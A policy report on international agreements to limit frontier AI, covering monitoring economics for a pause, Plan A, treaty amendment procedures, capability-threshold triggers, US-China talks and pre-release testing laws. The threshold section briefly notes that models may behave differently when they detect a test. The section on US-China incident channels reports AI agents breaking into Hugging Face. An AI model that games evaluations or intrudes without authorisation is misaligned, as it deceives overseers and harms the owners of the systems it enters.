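Gan then asks whether both countries would pay for enough monitoring to deter cheating. In the main example, the two countries have the same payoffs and costs.

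| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *C* | A country's payoff when both keep to the pause, before monitoring costs | 2.5 |
| *T* | Its payoff when it cheats and the rival does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| *R* | Its payoff when both race | 1.0 |
| *S* | Its payoff when it keeps waiting while the rival advances | 0.6 |
| *m* | Monitoring intensity, the average rate at which inspectors would find a continuing violation, per month | Set by the agreement |
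| *η* | The cost to each country of one unit of *m* | 27 |
| *w* | The response window, in months | 12 at the start |
| *ξ* | The temptation to cheat, ln[(*T* − *R*)/(*C* − *R*)] | 0.383 |

Survival is assumed to be worth 1 to each country and full strategic control another 4, which they share equally unless one breaks out. The assumed chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if neither advances, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both cooperate, each country's payoff is therefore 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5.

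A cheat escapes detection throughout the window with probability *e*^(−*mw*) and receives *T*. Otherwise, the rival restarts its own programme and the cheat receives only *R*. Obeying is at least as good as cheating when

*m* ≥ *ξ*/*w*

so halving the window doubles the monitoring needed. But a country will join only if cooperation still pays at least as much as racing after it has paid for the monitoring, which requires

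*m* ≤ (*C* − *R*)/*η*

In the example this upper limit is 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings a month. The two limits meet when the window is 6.89 months.

| Months into the pause | Follower's window, in months | Monitoring needed | Payoff from cooperating after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.638 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.491 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.299 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.044 |
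| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.699 |

Racing has a payoff of 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would refuse to pay for the monitoring, even though it would still deter cheating. The latest they would accept it is month 18.9.

This date depends heavily on the cost of monitoring and the speed of the response. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement cannot start. If it costs half as much, cooperation can last at least until month 31.8. The model does not cover later dates, because the pause is due to end after 36 months and the leader would restart before a cheat could catch up. Each month that a government spends deciding how to respond shortens the agreement by about four months. A one-month delay moves its end from month 18.9 to month 14.8, and a two-month delay moves it to month 10.9.

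The countries can also make cooperation more valuable. If the follower agrees to do as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors can verify this, the end moves to month 25.5. The gain disappears if the extra verification raises monitoring costs by more than about 27 percent.

### How much weight the dates can bear

The dates come from a single preprint that appeared in November 2026. Nobody has measured the payoffs, which Gan chose for illustration. The algebra is simple, and its main threshold matches the one in the inspection game described earlier. A country gains 0.7 if its cheating succeeds and loses 1.5 if it fails, so the chance of detection has to be at least 0.7/2.2, or 32 percent, to deter cheating.

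This is enough to make cheating unprofitable on average, but it would leave a cautious government very exposed, because a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Inspectors would need an average of 31 months to find a violation. Reducing the chance of success to 10 percent would require a rate of about 0.19 findings a month at the start of the pause. At Gan's price, this would cost each country 5.2, more than three times what it gains from cooperating. Monitoring would have to be about 70 percent cheaper before the countries would pay for it.

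That may be achievable at declared sites. If Kimpson and colleagues' simulated meter misses one disguised run in seven after a day, its detection rate is equivalent to nearly 60 findings a month. Most of the cost of deterrence would then come from searching for undeclared sites, where the cost of one more finding is unknown. Gan also assumes that every finding is true and public. False alarms would make the agreement harder to sustain. So would the secrets that monitoring reveals, which *η* leaves out because it covers only the resources that monitoring uses.

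The most questionable assumption is that a country loses its strategic position as soon as a rival overtakes its paused AI. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule after 36 months and still reaches the final level of capability first, in month 39.6. The assumption therefore holds only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example because it allows a successful cyberattack. If only the final result matters, the follower's breakout is not decisive and the calculated window is too short.

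The threat to restart also has to be believable, which was Iklé's concern. In the main example it is, because racing is worth 1.0 and waiting is worth 0.6. But Gan took other figures from a scenario in which a race has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. At that level of risk, the leader would rather let the follower win than join the race. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, and the agreement is workable from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the chance of catastrophe is 28 percent, the threat is believable from the first day, but cooperation is worth so little that the agreement ends almost immediately.

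These results make 18.9 months useless as a forecast. The more reliable finding is that a compliant pause can become harder to defend as chips accumulate. This holds in all of Gan's variations that have a window to begin with, as long as a cheat can use the additional chips.

### Rivals who are nearly equal

The main example gives the leader an unusually weak rival. The follower's own research matches what the leader could do with 1.7 percent of its computing power, and the rest of the follower's progress comes from copying. A country that governments considered a serious competitor would probably do better, so Gan also considers stronger rivals.

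| Follower or equal rival | Window at the start, in months | Last month of cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Six months behind, with 81 percent of its progress from copying | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| Six months behind, with 41 percent from copying | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| Six months behind, with equal computing power and no copying | 4.4 | Never starts |
| Equal, when a nine-month lead is decisive | 9.0 | 5.7 |
| Equal, when a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.0 | 12.4 |
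| Equal, when an 18-month lead is decisive | 18.0 | 22.8 |

Deterring a follower with as much computing power as the leader takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as deterring the follower in the main example. But at half the monitoring cost, an agreement with that follower could at least begin. If a rival has a quarter of the leader's computing power, is six months behind and does not copy, Gan's formula gives an initial window of eight months and an agreement that lasts about three months.

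If the two sides are equally capable, the time available to respond to a violation depends almost entirely on how large a lead is decisive. If any lead is decisive, there is no time to respond and no monitoring can help. Military planners might be able to narrow down the size of a decisive lead for particular uses, such as cyberattacks, but it would change with every generation of models.

The division of power expected after a race also affects how long the agreement lasts. If the leader expects 55 percent of the control instead of half, the follower gains less from cooperating and the agreement ends in month 10.8 instead of month 18.9. A leader that wants a long agreement may therefore have to offer the follower better terms than the follower could expect from a race.

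### Rivals outside the agreement

A country that never signed the agreement can also catch up with the members. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI (2026)* considers a hypothetical outsider, previously far behind, that acquires enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit. The members would need time to restart their own programmes and stay ahead. The paper discusses how much notice a member should have to give before leaving in this case.

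The outsider would first have to build a data centre. The fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt site is 12 months, but one company has completed a frontier data centre in about four. If members had to give six months' notice before withdrawing, as under the INF Treaty, they could still be waiting to withdraw when the outsider began training. The outsider might need even less time if the agreement set its limit low enough to cover small data centres, which are easier to build.

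A short notice period also lets a member prepare secretly and leave when it suits that member best. Notice could instead depend on the reason for leaving. A member could suspend its obligations immediately if inspectors confirmed a violation or an outsider's breakout, but would have to wait several months if it had simply changed its mind. The United States did something similar in February 2019, when it suspended its obligations under the INF Treaty and gave six months' notice of withdrawal.

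### Could Plan A last five years?

The most detailed proposal for a long pause is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, published on 9 July 2026. Plan A's six authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The group's *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035, when AI is about as capable as the best human experts, and resume in 2040.

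Five years is more than three times as long as cooperation lasts in Gan's main example. A longer planned pause does not help. When Gan doubled the pause to 72 months in a version with slower AI development, cooperation still ended in month 19.1.

Some differences make Plan A look harder than Gan's example. In *Introducing Plan A (2026)*, an unofficial account, the blogger and project contributor Scott Alexander explains that both countries would raise their capability limits at the same rate and make the resulting AI available to everyone. They would therefore enter the pause as near equals. They would also pause roughly where Gan's scale of capability ends, so the example gives little indication of how quickly a cheat could advance from there.

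But Plan A would also limit the chips a cheat could use. Both countries would send all new chips, and move almost all existing ones, to data centres that the other side can inspect. Alexander reports an estimate that they could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. A project using the remaining 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

A rough calculation with Gan's assumptions supports this. If research speed grows with the square root of computing power, a project with 1.5 percent of a country's chips runs at about 12 percent of full speed. If it can never add more chips, it needs almost 12 years to make the progress that a full-speed programme would make in the first year. If its hidden stock doubles every six months, it needs a little over three years. Plan A's five-year pause therefore depends much more on keeping new chips out of hidden sites than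 on finding every chip already there.

The 1.5 percent may be optimistic, because the million or so chips that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain untraced are about 5 percent of the world total. With 5 percent, the same calculation gives about six and a half years, not much longer than the pause. Governments with access to sales records should be able to trace more chips than outside researchers can, and gathering all the missing chips into one project would be hard. Still, the margin is uncomfortably small, and *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges "substantial uncertainty" in the project's modelling of covert programmes.

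Better algorithms would reduce the margin further. A critic in the online discussion of *AI 2040* argues that researchers might publish a method efficient enough to create superhuman AI on modest hardware. Controls on large data centres would then achieve little. The plan includes measures to slow progress in algorithms, but this problem is more serious than that of the missing chips because a single published paper could reduce the time available to respond to every hidden project.

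AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that on-site inspectors would make it extremely difficult to run unapproved training unnoticed. That is probably right, but a government could also expel the inspectors and use the chips openly. Detection would then be immediate, and the outcome would depend on the response. By 2040 the government would have far more computing power than when it signed, so Gan's shrinking window would apply in full.

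Plan A's response is to destroy the computing power that countries have added since the agreement. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending (2026)*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, describes kill switches that the rival would control. Countries could instead build their new data centres abroad, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival could destroy them without attacking the owner's territory.

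In Gan's terms, this would undo the chip growth that shortens the window and restore much of the time that governments had at the start. It would also let each government cripple the other's AI industry without warning, so both would have to trust that nobody would use the switches by mistake, on false evidence or to win an unrelated dispute. A government that feared this might try to disable its switches before any violation occurred. The agreement would have to treat tampering with the switches as a violation and provide a response that did not require using the remaining ones.

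## Keeping agreed rules up to date when the technology moves faster than talks

In Plan A's scenario, the United States and China sign an agreement in 2029 that still has to work in 2040. Their negotiators would have to write rules for AI systems that nobody had built yet. Scholars of technology described this problem long before it applied to AI.

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but cannot yet foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. To deal with this problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, he advised preferring decisions that are easy to reverse. The American law professor Gary Marchant later wrote about the "pacing problem", the tendency of technology to change faster than the laws that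 govern it.

Faster lawmaking would ease Marchant's problem but not Collingridge's, because governments in 2026 would still not know which abilities of a 2030 model will matter. They also need rules they can revise as they learn. Treaties are slow to make and slow to revise, because governments have to agree on a text and then ratify it, and they often have to repeat both steps to change it.

### From first talks to first inspection

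| Agreement | Negotiation | Signature to entry into force | Entry into force to first inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | About 12 years (1980 to 1992) | 4 years 3 months | One to two months |
| New START | 1 year (2009 to 2010) | 10 months | Two months |
| Comprehensive test-ban treaty | 2 years 8 months (1994 to 1996) | Not in force after 30 years | No inspections yet |

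New START was quick to set up because its negotiators could reuse many of the definitions and procedures in START I, and the inspectors already knew most of the bases. Even so, neither country could inspect the other's missiles for 16 months, from the time START I expired in December 2009 until inspections resumed in April 2011.

The test-ban negotiators had a working monitoring system to write into the treaty. Governments had set up the Group of Scientific Experts in 1976, 18 years before the treaty negotiations began, to work out how countries could monitor a ban together. The group ran three international trials. Its members exchanged summary measurements of seismic signals in 1984 and full recordings in 1991. In 1995, while the diplomats were still negotiating, the group began running a prototype of the worldwide network, with a central data centre.

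The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty will not take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it, and nine of those ratifications are missing. Its monitoring network already operates and detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests, but countries can't request on-site inspections until the treaty takes effect. Technical preparation shortened the negotiation and produced useful monitoring, but it did not get all the required governments to ratify the treaty.

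AI would change a great deal during even the fastest of these negotiations. New START took two years from the decision to negotiate to the first inspection. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Several estimates from 2026 suggest that this length doubles about every four months. At that rate, it would double six times in two years, growing 64-fold. If the best models could do two-hour tasks at the start, they could do 128-hour tasks, or more than three weeks of work, by the end.

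The factor of 64 depends heavily on the doubling rate. If task length doubled every seven months, as it did on average between 2019 and 2025, it would grow about 11-fold in two years. The measure is also near the limit of its reliable range. METR warned in May 2026 that readings above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, and the best models had already reached about that level. If negotiators wrote this measure into a treaty today, it might be unusable by the time they signed.

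Task length is also a poor guide to how quickly a particular rule goes out of date. A duty to admit inspectors or report the location of chips could last for decades, while a list of dangerous abilities might need revision within a year. Negotiators can therefore put the durable duties in the treaty's main text and the numbers and lists somewhere easier to change.

### Signed but not ratified

*Signed but Not Sealed*, by Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, uses a database of 128 arms control agreements to study why some stall after signature. The ratification gap, or the share of signatories that have not ratified, was 25 percent for the Arms Trade Treaty and 27 percent for the Outer Space Treaty.

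The gap showed no statistically significant relationship with the number of verification mechanisms, the presence of dispute procedures, or whether an agreement had two parties or many. If anything, agreements with more verification had slightly smaller gaps. The study concludes that domestic politics is the likely cause, but bases this on earlier research and individual cases rather than its own data. In the United States, for example, a treaty needs the support of two thirds of the Senate, which rejected the test-ban treaty in 1999.

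The finding counts against the claim that strict inspections deter countries from joining, but it is weak evidence that they don't. A government that dislikes inspections can refuse to sign, or remove them from the text before it signs, and the ratification gap doesn't measure either decision. The number of mechanisms is also a crude measure of how demanding they are. The study came out of the two-day research sprint in Uppsala described earlier, and some of its figures differ from current UN records.

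A long wait for ratification is risky because the government that signed may lose power. The negotiators of the 2015 deal with Iran avoided the need for US Senate approval by making the deal a political agreement instead of a treaty. It took effect six months after they concluded it. But this also allowed a new American president to leave the deal in 2018 without asking the Senate.

### Changing the rules without a new treaty

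Governments can avoid some of this delay by agreeing at the start how they will make later changes.

The Chemical Weapons Convention keeps its lists of chemicals in an annex that members can change without ratifying the changes. When a member proposes a technical change, the OPCW's Director-General has 60 days to evaluate it, and the Executive Council has 90 days from receiving the proposal to make a recommendation. If the Council recommends the change and no member objects within another 90 days, it takes effect 180 days after the OPCW notifies members of the approval. If a member objects, the full conference of members decides. An undisputed change can therefore take about a year.

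The first change to the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of controlled chemicals took effect 20 months after the first proposal. In March 2018, attackers used a Novichok nerve agent against a former Russian intelligence officer in Salisbury, England. That October, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of these chemicals to the lists, and Russia put forward its own proposal. The treaty's member states approved both in November 2019, with changes to Russia's. The new lists took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack.

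A faster procedure for adding Novichoks to the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists would have saved a few months at most. Governments had known about the agents for decades, and a Soviet chemist had publicly revealed the programme in the early 1990s, but no member proposed listing them until someone had used one. The omission did less damage than it might have because the convention bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, listed or not. The lists mainly determine what members must declare and what inspectors routinely check. An AI agreement could likewise ban certain purposes in general terms and use a list to decide which models and sites need routine checks.

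The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has a stronger procedure, called an "adjustment", for tightening limits on chemicals it already covers. Members try to reach consensus, but if they fail, they can decide by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developing and developed countries. An adjustment binds every member, including those that voted against it, without ratification. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which each country has to ratify.

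The members used both procedures at a meeting in London in June 1990. The adjustment, which replaced a 50 percent cut in the main ozone-damaging chemicals with a complete phase-out, took effect about eight months later, in March 1991. The amendment took effect after 25 months, in August 1992, and only for the countries that had ratified it.

The US and Chinese governments are very unlikely to let other governments outvote them on the limits of their AI programmes. The international shipping rules offer a way round this by treating governments that don't object to an amendment as having accepted it. Under the 1960 safety convention, an amendment needed acceptance by two thirds of the members. Governments rarely objected but were slow to complete the paperwork, and none of the amendments adopted between 1966 and 1973 took effect. Under the 1974 convention, a technical amendment takes effect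 on a set date unless more than a third of the members object, or members with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage do.

After the attacks of September 2001, governments used this "tacit acceptance" to impose new security rules on ships and ports. They adopted the rules in December 2002, and the rules took effect in July 2004, less than 19 months later. An AI agreement could similarly lower a compute threshold by a fixed percentage every year unless both governments agreed to keep it unchanged, so neither government could block the reduction alone.

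Countries can also start applying a treaty before it formally binds them, which lawyers call provisional application. In September 2013, under threat of American air strikes, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and promised to apply it at once instead of waiting the usual 30 days. Inspectors reached Damascus on 1 October, 13 days before the convention formally bound Syria. They could move that quickly because the OPCW already had trained staff, equipment and procedures. Syria still carried out chemical attacks in later years, so the quick start did not ensure compliance. A new AI agreement could be applied just as promptly, but there would be no inspectors ready to check compliance.

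The IAEA's Additional Protocol was created to repair a verification system that had failed. In 1991, after the Gulf War, inspectors discovered the extent of Iraq's secret nuclear programme. The agency began reviewing its powers in 1993 and divided the improvements into two groups. The first group, which included taking environmental samples at places inspectors could already enter, needed no new legal authority, and the agency's board approved it in 1995. The second required the Additional Protocol, whose model text the board approved in May 1997. Each country then had to accept the protocol separately. Australia was the first, in December 1997, but most of the European Union followed only in 2004.

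The first half of that review is the better precedent for AI. It took two years because the agency used access that governments had already granted, whereas the model text of the Additional Protocol alone took four. Negotiators could make such updates easier by giving inspectors a broad right to use new measuring methods at declared sites, with limits on what the methods reveal. Those limits would have to address the danger Daley raised that future systems could extract secrets from stored data.

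### Duties that begin at a capability threshold

Governments can also cope with delay by negotiating a duty now that takes effect only when AI reaches a certain capability. For example, they could agree that once any model can do a defined set of tasks in biological weapons research, every developer above a certain size must get approval before training a larger model. This partly addresses Collingridge's dilemma, because governments would commit themselves while the restrictions were still hypothetical. Such a duty may also be easier to agree on while neither side knows who will reach the threshold first.

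In 1936 Britain, France and the United States agreed on a conditional rule. It limited the guns of new battleships to 14 inches, but the limit would rise to 16 inches if Japan or Italy had not accepted it by April 1937. Japan refused, so the limit rose. This trigger worked smoothly because everyone could see whether Japan had signed.

The treaty also limited battleships to 35,000 tons, but allowed its parties to exceed that if a country outside the agreement was building larger ones. By early 1938 the three governments suspected Japan of doing so and asked for an assurance that it wasn't. Japan refused. The three governments treated the refusal as sufficient grounds, and in June they raised the limit to 45,000 tons. Japan was building ships of more than 60,000 tons. An AI agreement should probably have a similar rule under which refusing a test has the same consequences as crossing the threshold.

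The naval triggers relaxed the rules for the countries that invoked them. An AI trigger would usually impose new duties, so a developer near the threshold would have a reason to deny having crossed it. The developer could test the model without the tools and instructions that bring out its best performance. The model may also behave differently when it detects a test, and the developer may have used it internally for months before any outsider could test it.

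A test can give the wrong answer even when nobody cheats. Suppose duties begin when a model completes at least half of a set of 50 independent tasks. A model whose true success rate is 55 percent would score below the threshold about one time in five, and a model with a true rate of 45 percent would reach it more than one time in four. With 500 tasks, both error rates would fall to about 1 percent. But if each task takes a skilled person 16 hours, doing every task once to set the standard would take about 8,000 hours, or four years of full-time work for one person. The tasks would also have to stay secret, because a developer that knew them could train its model to pass or fail.

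Governments need time after the threshold as well. If it takes *t* months for the new duties to take effect and the measured capability doubles every *d* months, the threshold has to be no higher than

danger level × 2^(−*t*/*d*)

With *d* = 4 and *t* = 8, the threshold has to be a quarter of the level that governments fear. If they spend another two months arguing about the test result, it has to be about 18 percent of that level. A threshold that low will impose duties on many harmless models. Governments can reduce this burden by arranging to respond faster, which allows a higher threshold. They could also use two thresholds, with the lower one triggering only more frequent testing.

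### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng set up an AI dialogue and held its first session during trade talks on 20–23 September 2026, according to a statement by China's commerce ministry reported in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. On 25 September, at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced that the next exchange would take place by November and that the two countries would establish a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Before the summit, Trump had said he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

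They did not say what counts as an incident. *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), a column in the Indian newspaper The Tribune, argues that the Moscow-Washington hotline of 1963 worked because both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like, whereas there is no shared definition of an AI incident.

Experts who spoke to the American broadcaster VOA offered different definitions. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent getting into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, which would clearly meet Triolo's definition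 but might not meet Chan's.

Triolo also pointed out that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. A government can't warn its rival about something it hasn't heard of, so the speed of the channel depends on national reporting rules.

Before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said the talks would cover ways to test advanced models and a direct channel for alerts, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. China's account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. The day after the meeting, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody had announced what the guardrails would contain,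 when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply.

The most specific result concerns military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Bessent as saying Trump and Xi had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The agreement extends a 2024 understanding between the two countries that covered only the use of nuclear weapons. However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it did not appear in any written statement after the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

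A commitment to have humans approve major operations would be very difficult to monitor. Satellites can photograph a missile launch, but the images can't show whether an officer approved it. Even complete records of approvals might not show whether the officer considered the decision or accepted a computer's recommendation in two seconds. The two governments would also have to agree on what counts as a "major" operation. For now the commitment is a statement of intent, which could still be useful if it shapes how each army designs its systems.

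The November meeting therefore happened on time but produced no rule that an inspector could check. Competition continued alongside the talks. Three days before the presidents met, Washington announced its new restrictions on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies, and Beijing threatened countermeasures.

### The call from 22 leaders

Other governments want an institution that does more than pass on messages. On 21 September 2026, Finland's president and Norway's prime minister launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that 22 leaders endorsed it, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and the European Commission. The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France were not among them.

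The leaders asked developers to accept mandatory testing before deployment and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also urged UN members to explore creating an international institution to set standards, enable verification, and bring governments together when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

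The call is not binding, and it does not specify the thresholds or create the institution. Creating one might take years. The IAEA, an obvious model, took more than three and a half years to get from President Eisenhower's proposal in December 1953 to a statute in force in July 1957, at a time when only a few countries could build a bomb.

The proposed duty to convene is the easiest part to set up early, because a meeting is easy to hold and commits governments to nothing. It would be more useful if the leaders also agreed on a default, such as a temporary duty to secure the weights of any model above the threshold until the meeting reached a decision. Otherwise, governments could meet each time they crossed a threshold without ever agreeing on new safeguards.

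Earlier appeals have not produced an agreement by their deadlines. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent figures called for an international agreement on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026 (MLex, *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates*, 2025). At the start of December 2026, governments had declarations and a dialogue, but no binding red lines.

### Building confidence or negotiating limits

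An analysis in War on the Rocks (2026) argues for confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to improve communication and reduce secrecy between rivals. It argues that great powers have little interest in new arms control, that cheating on AI limits would be hard to detect, and that no government wants to restrict a technology whose military value is still uncertain. The September agreement fits this approach because it does not limit what either country may build.

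Confidence-building has a reasonable record. Governments can set up crisis communication channels quickly and find new uses for them later, with little need for ratification. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the 1963 hotline within eight months of the Cuban Missile Crisis, and the United States used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1987 the two governments added permanent centres for exchanging warnings, and in 2013 the United States and Russia extended the centres' work to cyber incidents. In October 2016 President Obama used the hotline to warn Putin about interference in the American election.

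A government can also abandon a confidence-building measure quickly. Russia stopped sharing military information under a European confidence-building agreement in 2023. War on the Rocks acknowledges this weakness and warns that the talks can become an end in themselves. The more serious problem for AI is that a hotline carries only what a government chooses to send. It could help with an accident that both sides want to contain, but it would not reveal a secret training run.

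In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues come closest to arguing that this approach is too slow. They argue that military AI is improving too fast for any diplomatic process to keep up, and that concerned governments should stop waiting for consensus. Nearly 40 percent of the 128 arms control agreements in their data have no oversight. Governments made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

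One proposed model is the Oslo Process, in which governments frustrated by vetoes at the UN negotiated a ban on cluster munitions among themselves. The participants committed to a goal before they started, set a two-year deadline, allowed voting and included civil society groups. They began in February 2007 and opened the treaty for signature in December 2008. In all, 111 countries signed it, but the United States, Russia and China did not, and Russia and Ukraine have since used the weapons.

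Cluster munitions suited this method because many armies owned them, so each country that joined the treaty reduced the number of potential users. The most advanced AI developers are concentrated in the United States and China, so a treaty without those two countries would give inspectors no access to the companies that matter most. Wan and colleagues write about autonomous weapons, where their proposal is more convincing because many more countries could build or buy them.

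Confidence-building probably doesn't have to come first either, because the technical work doesn't depend on trust between presidents. Fortune (2026) describes an open letter from July that called for internationally coordinated tools to verify a slowdown in AI development. The Group of Scientific Experts developed its tools during years when a treaty looked unlikely, and the governments behind the September call could do the same at home. The United Arab Emirates endorsed that call and is buying tens of thousands of advanced chips, so it could let an international team practise inspecting one of its data centres by looking for a hidden training run. If the team succeeded, Washington and Beijing would have a tested procedure to adopt when an incident made them want one.

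## Tests and approvals before an AI system is released

The United States and China have not agreed on any test that a model must pass before release, so how much a model is checked depends on national laws and company promises. Most of the new laws require developers to write and publish documents. China is the main exception, because a company there usually needs official approval before it can offer a chatbot to the public.

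### What the laws require, and when

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will. Developers plan large training runs in detail, so the Commission can often hear of a model before its training ends. The developer must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. Companies that have signed the Act's code of practice send the Commission a report on each such model by the time they release it, but they do not need its approval.

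The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. These powers are useful when customers use a model over a network, but a recall would achieve much less once the weights are published. For open models, the developer's own tests are therefore the main safeguard that comes early enough.

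The Act also covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers. Providers will have to complete a conformity assessment before selling one, although for most uses they will do it themselves. Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, criticises these assessments as episodic and based on documents, and argues that compliance is hard to verify once a system is on sale. The duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law called the Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Most systems already on the market when the duties begin will be exempt until their design changes significantly, which gives providers a reason to release early.

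Since 1 January 2026, California's frontier law, SB 53, has required large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a report on their risk assessments and any part outside evaluators played in them. The state does not examine the model before release. A developer that breaks its own plan risks a penalty of up to $1 million, about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company the law counts as large. A developer can change its plan, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. California has since passed a law on AI auditing, which does not require state approval for release either.

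New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers had to start registering in November 2026. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law instead relies mainly on published safety plans and incident reports, as California's does. In Illinois, SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028. An annual audit may reveal that a company skipped a test it had promised, but the company could release several models between audits.

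China's rules of August 2023 apply to generative AI services that could influence public opinion, which in practice includes most public chatbots. A company offering such a service must assess its security and file it with the internet regulator, and officials often test the service before they accept the filing. Under the accompanying standard, the company prepares at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The questions concentrate on forbidden content, much of it political, so a model that can plan a cyberattack could still pass. The rules also exempt systems that a company uses only internally.

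| Rule | Main duty | When | Official approval needed first? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act, largest general-purpose models** | Notification, tests by the developer and a model report | Before and at release | No | In force; Commission can enforce it since August 2026 |
| **EU AI Act, high-risk systems** | Conformity assessment | Before release | Seldom, because most providers assess themselves | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
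| **California SB 53** | Published plan and risk report | At release | No | In force since January 2026 |
| **New York RAISE Act** | Published safety plan and incident reports | At release and afterwards | No | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| **Illinois SB 315** | Independent audit | Every year | No | Audits begin in 2028 |
| **China's generative AI rules** | Security assessment and filing | Before public launch | In practice, yes | In force since August 2023 |

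### Who sees a model before the public does

American federal law does not require AI models to be tested before release, but the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models under agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These agreements give it access before and after release. CAISI has no legal authority to delay or block a release, or to publish its findings, so a hospital or bank that buys a model has no right to see the results.

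President Trump created a second route in June 2026 with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order directs the National Security Agency (NSA) to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. A developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before giving it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The public release may come later still. The order covers only models with advanced cyber abilities, so a model that is dangerous mainly because of its knowledge of biology could fall outside it.

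The order explicitly does not authorise any compulsory licence. Officials had finished the voluntary framework by 3 August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Forlini (2026) reported the next day that the White House would show it only to selected companies. The test questions need to stay secret, but there is much less reason to hide how long the review takes, who carries it out and what happens when a model does badly. Without those facts, outsiders cannot tell whether a participating company had a thorough review or a brief demonstration.

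Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release, with their developers' agreement. It publishes some of its results but cannot prevent a release.

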